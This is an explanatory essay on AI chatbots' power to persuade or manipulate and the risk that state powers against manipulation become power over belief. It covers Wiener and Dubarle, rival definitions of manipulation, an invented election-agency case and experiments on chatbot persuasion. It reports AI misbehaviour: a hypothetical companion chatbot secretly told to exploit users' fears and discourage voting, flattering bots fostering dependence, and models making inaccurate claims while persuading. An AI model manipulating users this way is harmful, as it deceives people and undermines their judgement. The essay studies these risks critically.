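# AI manipulation and government power over belief: the conflict between two fears

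## The two fears and where they meet

Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems can change what people believe, and this ability has led to two fears. One is that the systems, or the companies and campaigns that run them, will manipulate individuals, moving them towards a product or a candidate by means they do not notice and would object to if they did. The other is that a government that takes legal power to stop such manipulation will also gain a say over what its citizens hear. It may use that say for its own ends, or use the same systems to manipulate the public itself.

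Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or not and whether intentionally or not. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately leave intention out of the definition. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom the company asked in 2022 to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, though Google had never meant it to persuade him of that, and he went public after Google put him on leave. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses a person's awareness or judgement, though philosophers and lawyers dispute exactly where it begins.

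Both fears are about power over belief, meaning the ability to decide, for many people at once, which claims and arguments they encounter and how persuasively these are presented. A supplier, meaning a company that builds an AI model and decides what it will and will not say, has some of this power just by doing business. A state can get it by running persuasive systems of its own or by controlling what suppliers' systems may say. A censor can have this power without writing any arguments, because the ability to take any argument out of circulation gives considerable influence over which of the remaining ones win.

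*Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) argues that AI, "like the state", gives others new powers over people's lives. It starts from the British barrister Jamie Susskind, who holds that the dominant political question of the twentieth century was how much of collective life the state should determine, and that today's question is how far powerful digital systems should direct people's lives, and on what terms. The two questions are hard to separate because anyone who wants digital systems restrained will usually look to the state to do it, which reopens the older question.

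### The governing machine of 1948

The problem is about as old as the computer. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, reviewed it in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that almost no machine that could be called a computer existed anywhere at the time, and certainly none in France. Dubarle devoted most of the review to the new calculators and their likeness to the nervous system, then turned to politics in the last third.

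His reasoning, in the French text that Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, is roughly that an apparatus could collect information, about markets for example, and work out from the average psychology of the population how the situation will most probably develop. It could work with probabilities, which are all that human affairs yield, because anti-aircraft predictors already did so when they estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would be a moment later. It could also, in principle, pick the best response, if a machine can pick moves at chess. Government would then resemble the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had formalized, but with incomplete rules and many players. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player at every level and the only one to coordinate all the levels. It could leave everybody else a choice between near-immediate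 ruin and cooperation with the plan, just by playing the game, without violence.

Dubarle did not expect to see it soon. People react to results, and their reactions change the rules mid-game; the Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's election. As far as he could judge, only two conditions, either of which would be enough, could keep the game stable enough to steer. Either most players remain so unaware that informed players can exploit them and may even paralyse their awareness, or people have enough goodwill to leave matters to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. These conditions fit the present dispute rather closely. Critics of AI manipulation worry about public unawareness, while critics of a state guardian worry about deference to a privileged few, which in Dubarle's account requires no deceit.

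In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) called the review very penetrating and quoted it at length in English, but the translation changes an important point. Dubarle's machine takes into account the "mesures" that can be taken at a given moment, which most naturally means the steps open to a government. Wiener's version turns these into quantities that can be measured. The French therefore describes a machine that tries out policies on the public in advance, while the machine in the English version seems more like a very good opinion poll.

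In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener replied that nobody need fear the machine taking control by itself, because it was far too crude. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also do so without the machines, through techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if they had been conceived mechanically. He thought both sides of the Cold War already had a sort of governing machine, a mechanistic technique suited to "a machine-like group of men". In *Cybernetics* he had already expressed only "a very slight hope" that the good of the new science would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power.

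By September 1950, Dubarle was less worried. According to Triclot, he told readers of the journal *Esprit* that month that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Wiener's point about the users of the machine holds regardless of the hardware, but his reassurance depended on the limits of the machines of his day. He wrote that people had been saved so far because the machine could not yet take into account the vast range of probability in human situations, and Dubarle's apparatus accordingly worked from averages. A chatbot does not have to rely on averages, because it can put a different argument to each person and keep arguing when that person objects.

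Dubarle also left out companies. He assigned the machine to the state, which Triclot connects with the French engineering of the time, in which Louis Couffignal modeled his calculating machine on an office full of clerks.

### The individual, the supplier and the state

Private companies now build most of the AI systems in wide use, so the conflict involves companies as well as governments and the public, and each of the three can affect the other two.

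The supplier's power over the individual comes from closeness as much as from size. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot created by Microsoft's Asian arm, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Burtell and Woodside cite an in-house study in which its conversations averaged 23 turns a session, compared with nine for text messages between people. A company's own figures deserve some caution, but broadcasters could not hold conversations like these with their audiences. The supplier also learns about the user during the conversations. The individual, however, can sue or leave. A ruling against Air Canada held the airline to a promise made by its customer-service chatbot. Leaving is easier when there are alternatives, and Sanders and Schneier point to the open models of non-profit groups such as EleutherAI. They also warn that a service which holds a user's personal history is hard to give up,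 and suggest that regulators could require companies to let users take that history to another service.

The state and suppliers influence each other by more familiar means. The state can tax a supplier, fine it or shut it out of the market. Officials can also get what they want through threats or requests, without a legal order, a practice known as informal pressure or jawboning. Suppliers lobby in return, as the industry did against the AI laws that California passed in 2025. They also have a resource that a steel company lacks, because voters talk with their product every day.

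Citizens can vote a government out or take it to court. The state can address them through its own chatbot, or indirectly by telling a supplier what to say. Sanders and Schneier welcome the public AI models being built in Singapore, Indonesia and Switzerland, because a public body has no profit motive to distort the product. That is an advantage over a company that depends on holding people's attention. But governments have other motives that companies lack, so much depends on who can alter a public model and whether outsiders can see the changes.

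Individuals can also use AI to manipulate others. A campaigner can use a supplier's model to write to millions of voters, each in different words, and so can a foreign intelligence service or a gang of fraudsters. Burtell and Woodside suggest that if the law bars commercial actors from certain kinds of persuasive AI, persuasive power may shift towards states or criminals. This possibility links the two fears, but Burtell and Woodside give no example of such a shift.

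### How a chatbot's answers take shape

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what should come next, based on a vast number of examples. Someone can shape its answers, and so steer what users believe, by changing the text it learns from, its later tuning, the instructions hidden from users, or the topics it refuses to discuss.

A model picks up the errors and biases in its training text. Burtell and Woodside illustrate how models repeat human misconceptions with OpenAI's GPT-3, which answered that global warming is a hoax when asked what we can learn about it from cold weather. Presumably nobody planned that answer, but the people who choose the training text can also bias a model deliberately, and so can anyone who publishes enough material for suppliers to collect.

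The supplier then tunes the model, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the supplier adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Burtell and Woodside report that this raised the score of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, from about 29% to about 59% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model answers questions truthfully. The increase benefits users, but it also gives some idea of how far a supplier can shift a model's statements of fact after the main training. Judges given different instructions could have shifted them in another direction.

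Retuning a model takes data and computing time, but a hidden instruction takes only minutes to write. The supplier, or a business that rents the model, can start every conversation with text that tells the model what role to play, what to avoid and whose products to mention. The user normally sees none of this text, which can differ between countries or even between users.

Refusals are the bluntest of these controls. Suppliers train models to decline certain requests, and separate filters may catch others. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give a prepared reply to particular kinds of request. Burtell and Woodside noticed that, because each answer builds on the conversation before it, the model would sometimes go on confidently affirming its position whether or not the original statement was true. Users can at least see that a refusal has closed a subject, and can ask elsewhere. An instruction to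 dwell on one side of a question gives them no such sign, and even the supplier may not notice a slant in the training text.

A state can intervene at any of these points by regulating the training text, setting standards for the tuning, dictating an instruction or listing the forbidden subjects. No official has to write a false sentence to do any of this.

### An invented case: the voter-protection agency

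Suppose a country creates an agency to protect its elections. The law gives the agency a protective power, meaning legal authority to prevent manipulation. During a campaign, the agency may block any chatbot that "manipulates voters", but the law does not define that phrase. The prime minister appoints the agency's director and can dismiss her.

In the first case, a companion chatbot with two million users has begun asking them what they thought of each televised debate. (Burtell and Woodside imagine a similar scene, in which a virtual partner casts doubt on one candidate's competence.) The supplier has taken money from a candidate's backers and added a hidden instruction to find out what each user fears, link that fear to the rival candidate, and discourage users who won't change their minds from voting. The agency's inspectors obtain the instruction and the conversation records, and the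 director blocks the chatbot eleven days before the vote. She is right to block it, because without the agency the scheme would have continued until polling day and most of its targets would never have known about it.

The government loses the election anyway. The new prime minister replaces the director with a party colleague and brings in a pension reform. By the next campaign, a general-purpose chatbot from a different supplier is answering questions about the reform. Its answers are accurate, and they are effective because the chatbot has a rough estimate of each user's income and starts with what that user stands to lose. The new director concludes that it manipulates voters by exploiting older people's anxiety about money. He uses the same inspectors and clause to block it.

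Or he telephones the supplier instead of issuing an order. The supplier remembers what happened to the companion chatbot and adds an instruction of its own, so that questions about pensions now get a short neutral paragraph and a link to the ministry. Users don't notice the change, and there is no decision anyone can appeal.

The law and the technology are the same in both cases, but in the second the agency has been captured, meaning that its power now serves a faction instead of the public. The undefined phrase in the law made this easy because it gave officials discretion to decide which influence the law forbids. A tighter definition, a judge, or a fixed term of office for the first director might have stopped the second, but any of these could also have slowed the first director down in the eleven days she had. Even a director acting in good faith might have signed the second director's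 order, given the same records, because an argument that opens with a listener's own losses can be either the most relevant thing anyone has told him or a way of frightening him out of thinking.

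## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The pension chatbot in the invented case told its users nothing false. It started with what each of them stood to lose, and the new director called that manipulation. Whether he was right depends on what the word means, and experts use it in several incompatible ways. They agree more about two related ideas, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons she can examine and reject. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, but she knows what is happening and could explain it afterwards. Manipulation is neither, and it is much harder to define.

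*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten tactics that one person might use to change another's mind. They include charming the person, nagging them, exaggerating, making them feel guilty, and heightening one of their fears. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation. Most theorists look for something the tactics share, though a significant minority doubt that any definition will cover them all.

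### Four definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the person is not conscious of it, or if the influencer keeps her from becoming conscious of it by "undermining usually reliable assumptions". Because the test is awareness, a person can decide rationally and still be manipulated. Their example is a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade fine martinis in front of him are not manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing and resist it. Other friends, who know that he worries about his weight, quietly post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. These friends have manipulated him, even though he stays sober, as he thinks he should.

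On this account, influence counts as manipulation only if it is intentionally hidden and affects someone's decision. Outsiders can seldom establish that. Susser and colleagues therefore turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. These practices are typically hidden, exploit a weakness and target particular people, though only the hiding is essential. A leaked Facebook document from 2017 described how the company could detect when teenagers felt stressed or useless. If Facebook let advertisers target them at those moments, which it denies, Susser and colleagues consider the practice clearly manipulative. Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road do not qualify, because drivers can recognize the pressure. They might qualify if Uber secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills were due.

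People often call guilt trips and nagging manipulation even though both are hard to miss, which is the obvious objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who sees the pressure and gives in has either faced an irresistible incentive, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason. That reply is consistent, but it means several of Irving's tactics don't count as manipulation.

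In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) counts an attempt to influence people's choices as manipulation insofar as it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". This definition does not require anything to be hidden. He includes "sufficiently" because without it a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator. The word also allows for degrees of manipulation, from subliminal advertising down to a nostalgic commercial for a slide projector.

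Susser and colleagues object that how much engagement is sufficient is a question about values. They add that if police are justified in deceiving a kidnapper, Sunstein would have to say that they engaged the kidnapper's reflection sufficiently and so did not manipulate him. The point about the kidnapper seems mistaken, because Sunstein had already explained in a footnote that "sufficiently" refers to the amount of reflection, whatever the justification for bypassing it. His later reply to critics, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, also separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it might be justified. The point about values stands, and Sunstein more or less accepts it, since he deliberately leaves open how much reflection is sufficient.

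The philosopher Robert Noggle regards manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his account, as Susser and colleagues summarize it, beliefs, desires and emotions are like levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator pushes a lever away from the setting that he himself thinks is right. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant attempt of its kind. One odd result is that someone who terrifies people about a nonexistent danger is not manipulating them if he believes in it. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, keeps the ideal settings but asks whether the influenced person really falls short of them, in ways that are typically bad for her, whatever the manipulator thinks. On her account the sincere alarmist is a manipulator,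 but calling him one requires someone to judge that he is wrong.

Governments are more likely to have seen the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organizations helped to review. The report describes manipulation as "influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding", and rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse" what they come to believe. This is a working distinction, and the report acknowledges that researchers dispute it. It is also a little unstable, because a few lines earlier the report refers to people's "awareness or consent", and a person can understand an influence without consenting to it. The report also discusses unintended manipulative effects, whereas Susser and colleagues, Sunstein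 and Noggle all require someone who intends the influence.

### The same five cases

A chatbot might answer a question about a proposed dam with forty accurate statements in under a minute, all of them against the dam. On the hidden-influence view, this is manipulation if the user assumes she is getting a fair summary while the operator has secretly told the chatbot to overwhelm her. If the chatbot says which side it is on, the influence is not hidden. Sunstein says it is hard to complain of manipulation when someone is "just providing the facts", but he makes an exception for true information that fixes attention on one aspect of a question, such as a label on genetically modified food. He would probably object to the forty statements too, because they arrive too fast for anyone to weigh them. For Noggle, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the operator thinks the overall picture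 is misleading. The user also lacks full understanding in the sense of the *International AI Safety Report*, but so does a layman who hurries through a good encyclopedia article.

A flattering companion chatbot raises the problem of intention. Suppose it tells a lonely man that his opinions are unusually shrewd, and he comes to rely on it. Perhaps nobody planned this. Bengio and colleagues report that products optimized for engagement, including some companion chatbots, can foster dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs, and that training on users' approval may reward a model for manipulating them. They can call the result manipulative even if nobody is at fault, but the other three definitions require someone to be responsible. A supplier that sees the dependence in its records and keeps tuning for it arguably intends it. By then a reasonable person would also expect the result, which is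 enough for a manipulative practice. Sunstein does not regard lifting someone's mood, for example by taking him to lunch, as manipulation unless it is meant to influence a choice. Flattery used to keep the man subscribed would meet that condition.

Governments use fear openly, and definitions of manipulation differ on whether openness keeps this from being manipulative. Susser and colleagues say the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets aren't manipulative, because anyone can guess that health officials put them there to frighten people out of smoking. They would change their minds if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to drive smokers to drink. Sunstein is stricter. He thinks it can count as mild manipulation for officials to warn that ignoring their advice will triple people's risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, though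 the warning may be justified if it saves lives. He also argues that neither transparency nor democratic authorization justifies manipulation, whereas for Susser and colleagues, truly transparent influence isn't manipulation at all. Noggle would ask whether the officials themselves think the fear fits the danger, which they presumably do for smoking but not for the tripled risk. Some legal definitions exempt health campaigns for another reason. Helen Norton's, which Cheong quotes in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, covers only covert influence that works to the speaker's advantage, and a health ministry may gain nothing.

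If officials enrol workers in a pension plan by default and let them opt out, many will stay in through inertia. Sunstein does not call this manipulation so long as the officials hide nothing, because some default is unavoidable and people do reject defaults they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the point about unavoidability with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another but a man is still not entitled to shove a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Officials can often avoid a default anyway by making people choose, which a review of Sunstein in The New Republic recommends for decisions as weighty as organ donation. Susser and colleagues would not call an announced default manipulation. Noggle's definition hardly applies, because a worker who never looks at the form has formed no faulty belief or desire. Yet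 that worker is also not fully aware of the influence, so on a literal reading of the *International AI Safety Report* the officials have manipulated him, and setting an office printer to print on both sides by default would be manipulation too.

Even talking someone out of a conspiracy theory can count as manipulation on some accounts, if the aim is hidden. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories they held. One participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. GPT-4 replied that the fuel does burn well below the melting point of steel, but that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius and the towers could fall without any of it melting. Sunstein would not object to this, and neither would Noggle if the researchers believed the explanation.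 But if a user thinks he is having an open-ended chat and the operator has concealed the instruction to change his mind, he is in the same position as the martini drinker whose friends posted the articles. On the hidden-influence view he has been manipulated, even if the facts are true and he is better off. Bengio and colleagues seem undecided. They call the experiment an example of "arguably beneficial persuasion", but list it among their estimates of how well models can manipulate.

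Some of the verdicts below are the theorists' own, such as Sunstein's on defaults. The others are inferences from the wording of the definitions, and some are more certain than others.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Trickery | Lack of full awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of true facts | If the aim is concealed | Probably | If the sender thinks the picture misleading | Probably |
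| Flattering companion | If the supplier means it and hides it | If meant to steer a choice | If the supplier thinks the praise undeserved | Yes, even if unintended |
| Frightening health campaign | No, if its purpose is plain | Sometimes, perhaps justifiably | If officials exaggerate | Probably not |
| Official default | No, if announced | No, if nothing is hidden | Probably not | Yes, for people who never notice |
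| Chatbot against a conspiracy theory | If the aim is concealed | No | No, if the operator believes its case | Unclear |

### Whoever enforces the line has to choose it

An agency with the power to protect people from manipulation has to choose one of these definitions, or invent another, before it can decide whether to block the chatbot. Each definition would require its officials to answer a different kind of question. If manipulation means hidden influence, they must find out what a supplier concealed and what users would normally have assumed, and they can find at least some of that in documents. Sunstein's definition requires them to judge how much reflection is enough, which they can't learn from documents. Noggle's requires them to establish what the speaker really believed. Barnhill's is the most troubling for a state to use, because officials would have to decide which beliefs are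 true and which fears are fitting, and that is already a good part of power over belief. To rule that pensioners are too afraid of a reform, for example, officials would have to rule on how bad the reform is.

The pension chatbot shows how much discretion this leaves officials. A director who wanted to block it could cite Susser and colleagues, because the chatbot estimated each user's income and tailored its answers to the estimate without telling anyone. He would have to show that the supplier meant to exploit a weakness in secret, but he could plausibly argue that. A director who wanted to leave it alone could cite Sunstein's discussion of officials who stress what people will lose by wasting energy instead of what they will gain by saving it. Sunstein thinks there is a good argument that this is not manipulation, because people can still assess the overall effects. Each director would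 have a respectable authority, and a court that defers to expert agencies might well uphold either decision.

Sunstein's treatment of losses suggests a third possibility, that the verdict depends on whose interest the speaker serves. After a new regulation limited overdraft protection, a costly service, to customers who asked for it, American banks told customers "Don't lose" it. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call that manipulation. The banks used the same technique as the energy campaign, but they were serving themselves. If this is the test, a government will find it easy to believe that its own campaigns serve the public and that its critics' campaigns serve the critics.

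Although the four definitions draw the border in different places, subliminal advertising that works counts as manipulation under all of them. The companion chatbot in the invented case, with its secret instruction to play on users' fears, almost certainly does too. A legislature could limit a ban to cases that meet all four definitions, but a lot of ordinary politics falls just outside that overlap. One of Sunstein's examples is a campaign advertisement that sets accurate quotations, taken out of context, to frightening music. He finds manipulative features in such material, but he also thinks voters know what a campaign is and make allowances.

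Even if the state stayed out of it, someone would still have to decide what counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who monitors a model for manipulative outputs has to define manipulation first. A supplier that screens its own chatbot therefore makes the same disputed decision, usually without publishing its definition, and a user who disagrees can't challenge it in court.

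### Fraud and undue influence as models

Lawyers can fairly reply that the law is full of terms nobody can define to a philosopher's satisfaction. An American statute lets the Federal Trade Commission act against "unfair and deceptive" practices, and the European Union's AI law forbids certain manipulative techniques without defining manipulation. Courts work out what such words mean case by case. Posner, in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, a comment on Sunstein's article, argues that common-law courts and regulators have always treated manipulation as wrongful, as an indirect form of fraud. The manipulator profits by knowingly leaving someone's mistaken assumption uncorrected, or by counting on people to draw the wrong inference.

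Sunstein was more doubtful in 2015. He thought manipulation was so common, in families and friendships as well as markets, that the burdens of regulating it in general would far outweigh the benefits. He saw a stronger case for legal limits when the manipulator was self-interested or venal and succeeded in bypassing people's judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2025 he proposed a right against manipulation and worked out how it would apply to AI. Asked why the subject needed fresh thinking, he said in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) that AI, algorithms and social media had brought a particular capacity to manipulate people.

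The comparison with fraud works well where money changes hands. A court can calculate what the overdrafts cost the banks' customers. Undue influence may be an even better model for companion chatbots. Under that doctrine, a court can set aside a contract or a will that someone obtained by abusing another person's trust or dependence. The judge considers the relationship and who gained, and does not need to find a false statement. A judge could apply the doctrine if a lonely user signed his savings over to the company behind his companion chatbot.

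This approach works much less well for political belief. The central case of fraud is a false statement that harmed someone who relied on it, and judges extended the law from there. The forty facts about the dam, however, are all true. Posner's manipulator takes advantage of a mistake in a transaction, but a voter who changes her mind about pensions has made no transaction and may have corrected a mistake. In a fraud case, someone also has to complain of a loss, and a judge with no stake in the deal decides afterwards. The agency in the invented case acts on its own initiative, before the vote, on speech about the government that appointed its director.

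In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the US Supreme Court considered a speech that the Secretary of Agriculture had given before a referendum of wheat farmers. Sunstein calls the speech arguably manipulative, and a lower court had thought it misleading. The complaint failed because the Supreme Court found no evidence that the speech had misled any voter or influenced the result. Requiring such evidence would make it hard for an agency to silence a critic on a theory about older people's anxieties, although in this case the requirement protected a member of the government. It would also have stopped the first director from blocking the companion chatbot in the eleven days before the election, because she had the hidden instruction and the conversation records but no proof yet that anyone had changed their vote.

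## How strongly AI persuades and who gains from it

Researchers can almost never prove that a chatbot changed a particular person's vote, but they can measure the average effect on a large group by randomly assigning who talks to one. Several teams have now done this with many thousands of people. They measured persuasion, whether fair or unfair. Their chatbots mostly argued from facts, or from what looked like facts, so the results measure manipulation only if the definition includes presenting people with a large number of factual claims.

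### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also supported the study. The team preregistered its four experiments, meaning it published its plans before collecting the data. The experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, whom the team recruited and paid through the research website Prolific.

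In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, held a text conversation, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly matched participants with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them about the proposal or, in the control group, with a chatbot that talked about something other than politics. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The six AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20, were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

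The human persuaders ranged from Prolific workers to 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They still lost to the AI by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, lost by a wider margin.

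| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them. They became about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. (The last row of the table compares persuaders within the second experiment only. By the same method, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.) The team also estimated a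 separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants seem to have had little idea which claims were accurate, because the share of inaccurate ones was almost unrelated to their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

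This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but it doesn't show why. The team did not assign that number at random, and people also found the slower AI less enjoyable and less understanding. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot separate. Each claim may add a little; a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person; or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The third explanation would interest Sunstein, because people impressed by a list's length are hardly deliberating. The invented chatbot's forty true statements against a dam are close to the average number in the real conversations, though some of the statements in those conversations were false.

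Some of the AI's lead also came from the experiment's rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human side's messages, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office that could paste from a file of prepared answers would do better than a champion debater typing from scratch.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The sums are tiny, but giving away one's own money is stronger evidence of persuasion than moving a slider, and the canvassers were working for the cause they knew best.

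### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2026 chatbots had instructions to supply information because a much larger set of experiments had found that this worked best. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They varied the model's size, tuning, instructions and access to information about the user, and compared how far opinions moved.

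OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and the later GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Model size mattered less. A model trained with ten times the computing power moved people about 1.6 points further, but two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equal in size, and differed only in how OpenAI had tuned them, were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that persuasion researchers favour, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction.

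Personalization made the model only slightly more persuasive, which was surprising. Giving it details such as the user's views, age and party added 0.4 points on average and never as much as one point. This fits poorly with the common picture of AI manipulation, in which the model targets each voter's weaknesses. Someone with years of a person's private conversations might do better than a researcher with a short questionnaire, but these experiments don't directly support that.

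Using more information made the models less accurate. An automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of all claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods look more like a by-product than the reason it persuaded people. When the team told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining every technique shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with nearly 30% of the claims inaccurate.

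Opinions about policies are easier to move than opinions about famous politicians. Rand and others also ran an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election, which *Nature* published in the same month as the *Science* study. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale of support, with about a third of it remaining a month later. They say a realistic estimate for the effect of political advertising on vote choice is less than one percentage point. The Good Men Project reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points in versions of the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because most Americans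 had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris.

The participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). On the hidden-influence view, the AI's persuasion was therefore not manipulation, even though it worked. The models had instructions to stick to facts, but in all three countries they made more inaccurate claims for candidates on the right than for candidates on the left. That imbalance matters when both sides of a campaign depend on the same model.

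A quiz is a better test of deception because the answers are known. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and had a partner push them towards the right answer or the wrong one. The partner was either an older Claude model or a person paid for succeeding. When the partner pushed the wrong answer, people followed Claude 46% of the time and the human 35% of the time. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues think people comply less once they have seen that the AI is unreliable. A quiz taker may see that within ten questions, but a voter who hears a false figure about pensions may never learn that it was false.

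### How much survives outside the experiment

The sceptics' best figures come from the same researchers. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people from the first three of their experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI had moved these people 12.9 points immediately after the conversations, but only 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

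The follow-up was not preregistered, and the AI's true remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Still, it helps to answer the objection that participants had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since politeness is unlikely to have lasted ten months. For elections, the timing of the conversation now looks as important as how strongly it persuades, because a 13-point shift in the final week would probably affect the vote more than the same shift the previous winter.

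The results may also depend on who took part. Participants had signed up for paid surveys and spent about fifteen minutes discussing subjects such as taxation with a chatbot. In the 2025 experiments, they could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but continued for seven on average, so they weren't taking part only for the money. Outside a study, though, most people never start a political conversation with a chatbot, and those who do may already have strong opinions.

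Reach may matter more than skill. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Ben Tappin, one of the team, which found that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Suppose, for illustration, that an advertisement reaches half the electorate and moves those people by half a point. It shifts average opinion by a quarter of a point. A chatbot that moves people by ten points is twenty times as persuasive, but if only one voter in a hundred finishes the conversation, it shifts average opinion by a tenth of a point.

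Distrust might also limit how strongly AI persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but a suspicion of bias has more effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's own party weakened the correction by 28%. Because the chatbot was telling the truth, the warning helped people keep a false belief. Politicians could easily use such warnings to weaken any chatbot that contradicts them, although the chatbot in this study kept most of its effect.

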